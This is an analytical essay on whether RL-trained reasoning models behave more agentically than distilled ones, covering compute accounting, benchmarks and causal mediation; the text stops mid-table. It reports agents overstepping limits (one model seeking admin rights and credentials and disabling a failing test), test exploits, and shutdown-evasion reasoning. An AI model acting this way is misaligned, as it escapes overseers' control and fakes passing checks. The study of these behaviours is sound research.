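# Comparing distilled and reinforcement-learned reasoning models at equal capability

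## Distillation, reinforcement learning, and the difference between skill and agency

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers a question. The chain and the answer together are called a trace. Developers have two main ways to make a reasoning model from a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to continue ordinary text. In distillation, they collect traces from a stronger model, the teacher, and train the base model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), they have the base model attempt problems itself, check its answers automatically, and adjust it so that attempts with right answers become more likely. The resulting models are called distilled students and RL-trained students.

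Distillation and reinforcement learning (RL) can both produce models that solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear whether the two kinds of model behave alike. RL rewards the outcome regardless of how the model reached it, and some AI safety researchers suspect that this makes a model more agentic, meaning more inclined to pursue a goal by steps nobody asked for. An obvious way to test this is to train two models from the same base model, one by each method, and compare what they do when they meet an obstacle. But one usually ends up better at the tasks, and a model can look more agentic just because it is more skilled.

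### Two routes from one base model

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on both distillation and reinforcement learning (RL). The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using RL with no supervised stage beforehand. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and gave equally weighted rewards for correctness and for following the required format. After 10,400 steps, this training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

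The team tracked progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to score different models in the same way. The benchmark was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a number. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Researchers measure this kind of progress by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

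For distillation, the same team generated about 800,000 samples with DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero, and trained smaller open Qwen and Llama models to reproduce them. The team did not add an RL stage, although they expected one to raise the scores substantially.

Training by either route means lowering a loss, a number that the developers choose so that a lower value corresponds to a better model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. For supervised training, the loss is the cross-entropy

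$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response to it, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to that response, and $\pi_\beta$ is the source of the responses, which in distillation is the teacher. The loss falls as the student assigns more probability to what the teacher wrote. The formula does not depend on whether $y$ is correct, so the student also learns to reproduce any wrong solutions in the training data.

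For RL by the policy-gradient method, take a single problem $x$ on which the model has written $G$ attempts, $y_1$ to $y_G$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The texts now come from $\pi$, the model in training. The weight $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how much better attempt $i$ scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

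$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the four right attempts more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, no attempt stands out and the question contributes nothing. (The full GRPO objective also caps the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.)

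The losses differ in two ways. A distilled student trains on text that another model wrote, while an RL-trained student trains on text it generated itself. RL also uses negative advantages to lower the probability of wrong answers, which the supervised loss cannot do.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences matters, though for another trait than agency. They wanted to know why models forget less of their earlier abilities under RL than under supervised training, and they trained a small Qwen model on science questions with four objectives:

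| Objective | Whose text | Do wrong answers push back? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model's own | yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce (weight 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong) | the model's own | no |
| Ordinary supervised training | an outside source | no |
| SimPO (a loss that contrasts right and wrong answers) | an outside source | yes |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like supervised training. The source of the training text mattered much more than the learning signal from wrong answers. The researchers also used supervised learning to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. They concluded that forgetting depends on the distribution of text a model ends up with, regardless of the algorithm that produced it. Agentic behaviour may not work the same way, but if it does, a student could acquire much of what RL did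 to its teacher just by copying the teacher's text.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes on-policy distillation, a method between ordinary distillation and RL in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives feedback as it writes. The student trains on its own output, as in RL, but it learns to match the teacher and need not be rewarded for correct answers.

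### Which models took which route

Few released models are purely distilled or purely reinforcement-learned. The classification below draws on Guo and colleagues for the DeepSeek models and on *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for Microsoft's Phi-4 pair. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) gives the training histories of Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gives that of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model released with its intermediate checkpoints.

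| Model | Supervised stage | RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | none | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Qwen and Llama versions) | yes, on DeepSeek-R1's samples | none |
| Qwen3-8B | yes, with a larger Qwen3 model as teacher, partly on-policy | none |
| Phi-4-reasoning | yes, on curated traces | none |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes, on reasoning about safety rules | yes |
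| OLMo-3-7B-Think | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes, in alternation with RL | yes |

Hariri and colleagues warn against comparing one model from the distilled rows with one from the RL rows, because two released models may differ at once in their training signals, reasoning styles and compute budgets. The Phi-4 pair seems cleaner, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus had RL on top of supervised traces, so the pair shows what RL adds to imitation and provides little evidence about RL in place of imitation. Guo and colleagues came closer to the right design when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by RL and compared it with a distilled Qwen model of the same size, but they compared only benchmark scores, on which the distilled model was well ahead.

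### The question the comparison serves

The question is whether rewarding outcomes makes a model more agentic than imitating a model that RL has already shaped. Teachers used for distillation are usually RL-trained. DeepSeek-R1 had been through two RL stages before it wrote traces for its students, and Qwen3-8B's teacher had also been through RL. A distilled student may therefore pick up its teacher's habits as well as its mathematical skill. For instance, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that two students of DeepSeek-R1 with different base models responded in broadly similar ways to harmful requests once their traces opened with the same sentence.

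The main theoretical reason to expect a "yes" is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to want the same intermediate things, such as resources, freedom from interruption and continued operation. Alparslan and colleagues point out that RL is the first stage after pretraining that directly optimizes a language model's behaviour against an objective, so if the thesis applies to these models at all, RL is the place to look for it.

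There are also reasons to doubt this. The automatic checkers used in RL reward narrow things, like a correct number, and Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training may only concentrate the model on reasoning patterns that pass the check. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, at the same level of performance, RL moves a model less far from its starting point than supervised training does. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, policy gradient converges to the perfect solution nearest the starting point. On that view, the distilled student has moved further from the base model, in a direction set by its teacher's text.

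Alparslan and colleagues tested part of this question on 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 prompts, which probe for reasoning about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each response showed such reasoning. The share of responses that did was 25.0% after supervised training and 38.2% after a stage of training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% about 200 steps into RL, then fell to 11.8% in the final model. RL therefore appears to increase or reduce this reasoning depending on whether the comparison ends at step 200 or at the final model.

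These figures need some caution. A second judge model agreed with the first on 69% of verdicts on average, but on only 55% at the peak. The model only produced text in response to prompts and had no real system to act on. The study also has no separate distilled model for comparison, since the supervised checkpoint is an earlier stage of the model that later went through RL, and the design doesn't hold skill fixed while the training changes.

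### Skill, disposition and agentic rate

People use "more agentic" to mean different things that this comparison must keep separate. For example, someone might ask a coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, to fix a bug. It writes a plausible fix and tries to run the tests, but finds it doesn't have permission to read the test files.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes this situation as one of twelve faults introduced into otherwise solvable repair tasks. The proper response is to keep the fix and report that it is unverified. The paper lists guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling existing tests among the undesired responses. We can imagine three models in that position.

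- Model A tries the command again, gets the same error, and reports that the tests are blocked. Its trace mentions no way round the block.
- Model B notes in its trace that a credentials file elsewhere on the machine would probably give it access. It leaves the file alone and reports that the tests are blocked.
- Model C notes the same file, reads it, and runs the tests.

*Skill* is how well a model can do a task when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". By that standard, Models B and C have the skill to get round the block, and Model A seems to lack it. Model A may still be the best of the three at fixing bugs, because skill is specific to a task and a benchmark may not measure the skill that the workaround requires.

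*Disposition* is how likely a model is to act in a certain way when it could, and it is the difference between Model B and Model C. Many papers call it propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. Model A's disposition is unknown because it never had the option. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers some evidence that disposition matters separately from capability. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in how well they did on tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes test items with both a lower and an upper bound, which suits traits that a model can have too much or too little of.

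The *agentic rate* is the share of test episodes in which a model shows a predefined goal-directed behaviour that nobody asked for. If Model C reads the credentials file in 30 out of 100 episodes, its agentic rate is 30%. Models A and B both score zero, Model A because it found no workaround and Model B because it found one but did not use it. An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from the rate alone.

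Measured rates also depend on what the evaluator counts. Chen and colleagues count a forbidden request even when the system refuses it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass must be an exploit, meaning a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the intended task. An agent that tries to cheat and fails would raise the first kind of rate but not the second, which makes the second more sensitive to skill.

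Chen and colleagues showed that models' disposition can change while the models and their skill stay the same. They ran eight frontier models on faults that only outside help could fix. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash faced a read-only source folder and had enough evidence by its fifth step to establish that it needed a human. It still tried to gain administrator rights, find protected credentials and disable the failing test until it ran out of steps. Across the models, 3.89% of runs contained an undesired request after the evidence showed that outside help was needed. This fell to 0.68% when the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions that made stopping an acceptable outcome. Some of the drop may be mechanical, though, since calling the tool ends the run and leaves less time for misbehaviour.

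Can one measure disposition with skill already taken out? Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made an attempt. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

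where $S_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random, and $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best average score open to a model with the same capabilities. One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible two-block tower after measuring the blocks with a noisy ruler. Say that random choice gives a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model's measuring ability, tested separately, would support 18 cm, and that the model actually builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of what ability it has.

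Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Their method is limited for comparing distilled and RL-trained students because it measures effort towards the assigned goal, whereas the agentic rate concerns steps nobody requested. Models B and C might put equal effort into the bug itself and still differ in agentic rate. The method was also hard to apply to reasoning models, which in spring 2025 invented the environment's replies so often that systematic evaluation was difficult, and the published scores leave them out.

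## Equal training compute and the skill gap it leaves

One natural way to make the comparison fair is to give both students the same amount of training. Researchers measure training in compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) the hardware performs. Two students have equal training compute if they start from the same base model and their developers use the same number of FLOPs to turn each into a reasoning model. The base model's pretraining doesn't affect the comparison because both students share it.

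This definition does not specify which operations count as part of a student's training. Distillation and RL use compute for different things, and some of that work, such as training the teacher, may happen before anyone has thought of the student. Students trained with equal compute may also differ in skill, and it is hard to predict which will be more skilled.

### What each route pays for

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, use a standard formula in which training a model on a text costs three times as much as running the model over the text once. One such run is a forward pass. The rest of the cost is the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's weights. Writing a text costs about one forward pass over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. We can therefore take one forward pass of the student over one token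 as the unit of cost. (Long texts cost somewhat more per token than short ones, which the sums below ignore.)

The bill for distillation is then

$$C_{\text{distill}} = N L\left(\frac{\kappa}{a} + 3E\right) + T$$

where $N$ is the number of traces in the training set, $L$ their average length in tokens, and $E$ the number of times the student goes through the set. A token written by the teacher costs $\kappa$ units, and $a$ is the share of the teacher's traces that the developers keep after filtering. $T$ is the cost of training the teacher, or zero if the researchers decide not to count it.

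The bill for RL is

$$C_{\text{RL}} = S M L'\,(1 + 3 + r) + V$$

where $S$ is the number of steps, $M$ the number of attempts per step (the technical word is rollouts), and $L'$ their average length. The 1 pays for writing each token and the 3 for learning from it. The term $r$ is 1 if the algorithm also runs a reference copy of the model over every attempt, as the full version of GRPO does, and 0 otherwise. $V$ is the cost of checking the answers.

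A teacher can use less compute per token than its size suggests. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so it uses roughly as much compute per token as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter student. Some traces require almost no extra compute. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning models, reports that part of the distillation set came from correct attempts the teacher had already written during its own RL training.

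RL also uses compute to generate groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong, which contribute nothing to training. Mistral's team filtered out these groups before each update and also dropped the reference copy of the model, judging that it was not worth its compute. Checking answers with a program uses few FLOPs but still takes machine time. Mistral's checker ran each piece of code against 20 tests, with a limit of four seconds per test.

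Choosing the questions can take more compute than any of this, and a count that starts at the first RL step omits it. Mistral's team began with about 700,000 mathematics problems, of which 501,000 passed a format check. To find problems of the right difficulty, they had a model attempt each one 16 times, trained a better model by RL on the problems they kept, and had that model attempt all 501,000 another 16 times. Each round involved about 8 million attempts. DeepSeek's 10,000-step RL run on a 32-billion-parameter model, described below, involved about 5 million in total.

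The length of the attempts also changes during training, so equal numbers of steps do not mean equal compute. Mistral's team twice raised the length at which it began to penalize its larger model's attempts, taking it from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a hybrid method in which a teacher evaluates the student's own attempts. Each update needs the same number of passes as in GRPO, and the teacher is larger than the reference copy it replaces. After the initial stage, steps still took less time than in ordinary RL, because the student picked up the teacher's concise style and wrote shorter attempts.

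Some papers count GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run, instead of FLOPs. This is closer to what a developer pays, but it depends on how busy the software keeps the GPUs. According to *Magistral*, the longest attempts can take up to five times as long as the shortest, so GPUs sit idle if the system waits for a whole batch to finish. Two runs with equal FLOPs may therefore differ considerably in GPU-hours.

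### An invented example

Suppose a developer can either distil from 800,000 traces of 4,000 tokens each or run RL for 10,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 8 attempts of 4,000 tokens at each prompt. These numbers are invented but realistic in scale.

The traces contain 3.2 billion tokens. The RL run produces about 41 million attempts totaling 164 billion tokens, about 50 times as many. If each token takes the same compute on both routes, the RL student has used as much compute as the distilled student by about step 200, with 98% of the planned run left.

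A token takes 4 units of compute on either route if the student goes through the traces once, the developers keep every trace, the teacher's tokens take as much compute as the student's, and the RL algorithm uses no reference copy. The table shows the effect of counting more or less than this in the distillation total, excluding the compute used for checking.

| What the distillation bill covers | Bill (billions of units) | RL step with the same bill |
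|---|---|---|
| The student's updates only, on traces that someone has already published | 9.6 | 146 |
| Updates, plus writing by a teacher as cheap per token as the student | 12.8 | 195 |
| Updates, plus writing by a teacher 20 times as expensive per token | 73.6 | 1,123 |
| Updates, plus a one-sixth share of the cheap teacher's writing and of its own 10,000-step RL training | 119.4 | 1,821 |
| Updates, plus all of the cheap teacher's writing and RL training | 668.2 | 10,195 |

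At equal compute, an RL student may therefore have barely started training or have run past its planned end. By step 195 the model has made 800,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which made fewer attempts per step, reached that number around step 1,560 of 10,400. Its performance and response length jumped much later, at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length. *DeepSeek-R1* also tracks the word "wait", a sign that the model is reconsidering its work. The word was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

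If RL changes a model's behaviour late in training, a comparison that stops RL early will hardly test RL. The change might instead come early and then fade, as happened with the reasoning that Alparslan and colleagues looked for in OLMo-3-7B-Think. The choice of how to count the teacher's compute could therefore determine whether the RL-trained student looks more or less agentic.

### Whether to count the teacher's training

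For DeepSeek's own models, training the teacher took by far the most compute. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating supervised training data took 5,000 and training R1 took 41,000. At the paper's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $294,000.

The usual argument for leaving out the teacher's training compute is that the teacher already exists and serves many purposes. DeepSeek trained six distilled students on the same 800,000 samples, and other developers have since trained on R1's traces without having to train R1. The argument for including it is that distillation otherwise appears to need little compute only because someone else did the compute-intensive part. This matters when estimating how much compute it takes to reach a given level of skill from scratch.

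Distillation can take far less compute than RL if the teacher's compute is not counted. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports distilling a 32-billion-parameter model on 920 traces with at most 16 GPUs in about three hours, or about 48 GPU-hours. It reports that RL at that size typically requires more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, or more than 3,000 GPU-hours, though this figure describes typical practice, not a measured run.

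However, a teacher does not always need much training compute. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher for 125 RL steps of 1,024 attempts each, about a fortieth of the attempts in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter RL run. The teacher saw each problem with its solution and learned to write explanations that would help a student reach that solution. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on its 17,000 explanations averaged 73.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 71.5 for a student trained on the same number of processed traces from much larger models.

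Even here, the total training compute is hard to settle. Before RL, the 7-billion-parameter teacher went through a short supervised phase on an open set of reasoning traces, presumably written by an earlier model. If the total includes the teacher's training, it isn't obvious why it should exclude that earlier model's.

Which training compute to count probably depends on the purpose of the comparison. A sensible rule is to count whatever the person choosing between the two methods would have to pay for, and to report the rest separately so that others can apply their own rule.

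### The gaps that developers have measured

The best-known comparison, which favours distillation, is DeepSeek's January 2025 test of distilled and RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The RL run lasted over 10,000 steps and used mathematics, code and science questions. A few months later, Mistral ran a similar comparison on its own 24-billion-parameter model, using a teacher, Magistral Medium, that it had trained by RL alone. Both teams tested on four of the same benchmarks, or close versions of them, including MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

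| Benchmark | DeepSeek 32B, distilled | DeepSeek 32B, RL only | Mistral 24B, distilled | Mistral 24B, RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| GPQA | 62.1 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 | 52.2 | 46.4 |
| Average of the four | 71.55 | 58.45 | 68.55 | 69.10 |

DeepSeek's distilled student scored higher on every benchmark, by 13.1 points on average. The gap ranged from 2.7 points on MATH-500, where both models scored close to the maximum, to 25.6 points on AIME.

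Boizard and colleagues average all nine rows of Mistral's results and report 60.71 for the distilled model and 58.91 for the RL model. Two of those rows score the most common answer among 64 attempts at the AIME, so the average counts AIME twice. Without them the averages are 54.2 and 53.8, and RL is slightly ahead on the four benchmarks in the table, so the two models are close to tied. Mistral's team also chose its distilled checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, which may slightly inflate the distilled model's results.

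Neither team equalized compute. DeepSeek's distillation set had about 805,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, and the students trained on it two or three times. Including the compute the teacher used to generate the samples, this comes to between 31 and 44 billion units. The RL run, with 512 attempts per step and a reference copy of the model, would have used about 137 billion units if its attempts were as long as those samples. On this estimate, RL used three or four times as much compute and still produced a much weaker student. RL would have used less compute than distillation only if its attempts averaged fewer than about 1,700 tokens.

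This reverses if one counts the teacher's training. The 32-billion-parameter RL run was about as long as R1-Zero's, with the same number of attempts per step and similar compute per token, so it probably took something like R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours. Training the teacher took 147,000 in total. Mistral's team wanted the strongest small model it could make and ran each method as its own recipe required, so its near-tie doesn't compare the methods at equal compute either.

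Mistral's filtering of training problems may partly explain why its RL did so much better than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's early RL experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME, and the team concluded that RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity. Cetin and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model fails many questions on every attempt, which wastes the compute used on them, whereas every example in supervised training includes the correct response. Mistral removed problems that were too hard or too easy for its model to learn from, which should reduce this waste. But the two teams' pipelines differed in many ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of the filtering.

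### A study in which RL comes out ahead

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found the opposite order in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They gave both methods the same questions. For distillation, the teacher wrote one trace per question and the student trained on the set once. For RL, they used an existing open framework based on GRPO, with released checkpoints where available. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), Minerva Math and MATH-500.

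| Base model | Before training | Distilled | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 |

RL outperformed distillation on seven of the eight base models, usually by a few points but by 28 on Llama-3.1-8B. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often answers by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. Because the made-up output is often correct, RL reinforced this habit. The teacher's traces contained no such code, so distillation removed the habit.

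Several features of this set-up favour RL. Both methods used the same questions but not the same compute. GRPO needs a group of attempts at every question, so the RL student trained on at least several times as much text. Mistral's team also found that RL did best with a small set of clean, difficult problems, while distillation needed a wide variety of prompts, so a shared set chosen for RL is likely to suit RL better.

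The teacher was also modest, in most cases a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by RL. Javaheri and colleagues did try other teachers, but when they taught Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, the student's average fell from 80.1 to 54.4. They concluded that better distillation set-ups do not change the order. However, they limited every test answer to 2,048 tokens, and students of a teacher that writes long answers may have run out of space. By comparison, the mathematics traces in DeepSeek's distillation set averaged about 6,100 tokens.

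More compute would not necessarily have closed the gap between the distilled students and RL. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers tried three or eight traces per question and up to five passes through the data. GSM8K accuracy was between 44.6% and 46.4%, compared with 47.4% for one trace and one pass on the same questions, and 48.5% for RL. In this small case, distillation seems to have reached its limit with those questions and that teacher. Keeping only the teacher's correct traces did not put distillation ahead of RL either.

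Javaheri and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The distillation loss heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability widely, including over some wrong answers. RL concentrates probability on answers that already succeed. This would explain why RL is better on a single attempt even though distilled students did better with many attempts. But the argument applies to distillation in general, so it cannot by itself explain why DeepSeek found the reverse.

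The same paper extends the comparison to 32 billion parameters, but the evidence there is weaker because the models are public releases from different developers, who trained them on different data. Among models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with an RL method called DAPO averaged 93.6, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.4, and another trained with RL averaged only 85.1. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the weaker RL model's training questions were too easy for it.

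The token limit may matter here too. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.2 on MATH-500 in this test, whereas DeepSeek reported 94.3 for its own distilled 32-billion-parameter model with a limit of 32,768 tokens. If these are the same model, as the name suggests, the test set-up lowered its score by about 4 points, which is more than the gap between it and the DAPO model. Other differences in testing could explain some of the drop, and the DAPO model might also have scored better with a higher limit.

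Which method produces the more skilled model, and by how much, depends on the training recipe. DeepSeek's distilled student had a very strong teacher and a large, broad set of traces, and it easily outperformed the reinforcement-learned model. The distilled students in the September 2026 study had a modest teacher and one trace per question, and most of them did worse than their reinforcement-learned counterparts. None of these comparisons held compute equal, so they don't show how large the gap would be if it were.

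### What the compute-equivalent study equalizes

The subtitle of *Scale or Reason?* describes a compute-equivalent analysis of reasoning distillation, but the paper compares two kinds of distillation, not distillation with reinforcement learning. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. Boizard and colleagues then trained students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on either the full traces or the plain answers.

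At equal student size, training on traces beat training on plain answers in 28 of 40 comparisons. But traces are 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them takes much more compute. At equal training FLOPs, larger students trained on plain answers usually matched or beat smaller students trained on traces. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces while using a fifth of the training compute. Traces were competitive at equal compute mainly on open-ended tasks, for students of 7 billion parameters or more.

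The formula covers the compute used to train the student and, separately, to run it afterwards. It leaves out the compute the teacher uses to generate training text, and the study has no RL-trained students. Boizard and colleagues expect similar conclusions for RL because it usually takes more compute and does worse than distillation at these sizes, but they leave testing this to future work. The study does show that equalizing compute can reverse a ranking. However, it matches budgets by changing the student's size, which would not suit a comparison of agency. Comparing distillation with RL requires the same base model on both sides, so researchers would have to match compute by adjusting the amount of training.

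### When equal compute is the right comparison

Equal compute is the right basis for comparison when someone must choose a training method with a fixed compute budget. Suppose a company has 20,000 GPU-hours to train a coding agent. Training a teacher counts against those hours unless the company can download suitable traces for free. The company can then train one model with each method and compare their skill and agentic rates. Adjusting for the skill gap would be a mistake here, because the company will deploy the model with whatever skill its training produced. The comparison measures the total effect of the choice of method, including its effect on skill.

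The same reasoning applies to someone forecasting how models will behave if developers with similar budgets move from one method to the other. In practice, many developers would combine the two. Mistral trained its final small model with distillation and then RL, and it averaged 58.2 on the seven single-attempt benchmarks, about 4 points above either method alone. Javaheri and colleagues also got their best results from the combination on all five base models where they tried it. In both cases the combined model received extra training, so these results do not show that combining the methods would work better on a fixed budget.

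## How a skill gap can look like a difference in agency

Suppose researchers train two students from one base model with equal compute, run them on the same tasks, and find that the RL-trained student has the lower agentic rate. This result does not show that RL made the model less inclined to take steps nobody asked for, and the reason has three parts.

1. The training method changes skill. DeepSeek's distilled student came out well ahead of its RL-trained counterpart, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly found the reverse.
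2. Skill changes the agentic rate. A model has to find a way round an obstacle before it can take it, and a model that can do the task honestly has less need to look for one.
3. A difference in agentic rate between two students therefore mixes what the method did to their disposition with what it did to their skill.

The first premise is well supported. The comparisons behind it did not use equal compute, but equal compute would give equal skill only by coincidence. The second premise is less settled, and how much a skill gap matters depends on it.

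### Skill as a step on the causal path

The diagram for this argument has three boxes, labelled training method, skill and agentic rate. Arrows run from training method to skill and from skill to agentic rate. A third arrow runs directly from training method to agentic rate and represents the effects of training that don't go through skill, mainly changes in the model's disposition.

Skill is strictly a mediator in this comparison, though people often call it a confounder. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates confounding with data on 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. Price had almost no relation to sales in the data, although economic theory predicts that raising the price of any one car would reduce its sales. A likely reason is that a famous brand raises both the price a seller sets and the number of people who want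 the car. Brand is a confounder because it influences both price, the supposed cause, and sales, the outcome.

If researchers take two copies of the same base model and train each with a different method, the skill gap appears only after training. Skill is then a mediator, meaning that the method affects skill, which in turn affects the agentic rate. It is not a confounder, because it did not influence which method each student received.

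Comparisons between released models can also contain a true confounder. DeepSeek's team trained its largest base model with RL and its smaller ones mainly by distillation. Its early failures with RL on small models probably influenced that choice. Comparing R1-Zero with a small distilled student would therefore mix the effect of the training method with any difference in skill the base models had before reasoning training. Using the same base model for both methods removes this confounder but leaves the mediator in place.

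Adjusting for a confounder brings an estimate closer to the total effect of the method, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of that effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally advise against adjusting for things that happen after the treatment, except when researchers want the effect that bypasses the mediator, called the controlled direct effect. They warn that this estimate can also be wrong if something unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome.

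### Total effect and direct effect

Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if the RL-trained student shows the agentic behaviour in a test episode and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y(0)$ be the same for the distilled student. The total effect of choosing RL over distillation is

$$\text{TE} = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

where $E$ is the average over episodes. This is the RL-trained student's agentic rate minus the distilled student's, and researchers can measure it by training both students from one base model and running the same test on each.

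The direct effect also requires a level of skill, $s$. Write $Y(1, s)$ for what the RL-trained student would do if its skill were $s$, and $Y(0, s)$ for what the distilled student would do at that same skill. Then

$$\text{DE}(s) = E[\,Y(1, s) - Y(0, s)\,]$$

Researchers cannot set a model's skill to $s$ directly, because each student's skill results from its training. They have to estimate the direct effect, for instance by comparing versions of the two students that are equally skilled. The effect may also vary with $s$, so an estimate is incomplete without the skill level at which it holds.

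If the RL-trained student ends up with skill $s_1$ and the distilled student with $s_0$, the total effect splits into two parts:

$$\text{TE} = \text{DE}(s_1) + E[\,Y(0, s_1) - Y(0, s_0)\,]$$

The second part is how much the distilled student's agentic rate would change if its skill matched the RL-trained student's. A researcher who reports the total effect as a difference in disposition assumes this part is zero.

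### One disposition, two skill levels

An invented example shows how large that part can be, and that it can be positive or negative. Both students have a disposition of 0.3, meaning each takes an exploit in 30% of the episodes where one is available to it. The distilled student has a skill of 0.70 and the RL-trained student 0.45. For simplicity, skill is both the probability of solving the task honestly and the probability of finding the exploit.

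The agentic rate depends on when the option to exploit arises. An exploit might be *skill-limited*, meaning a model takes it only if the model can find it, or a *fallback*, meaning a model considers it only after the honest route has failed. It might also be both, if a model considers exploits only after failing and then still has to find one.

| When the exploit is an option | Rate | Distilled (skill 0.70) | RL-trained (skill 0.45) |
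|---|---|---|---|
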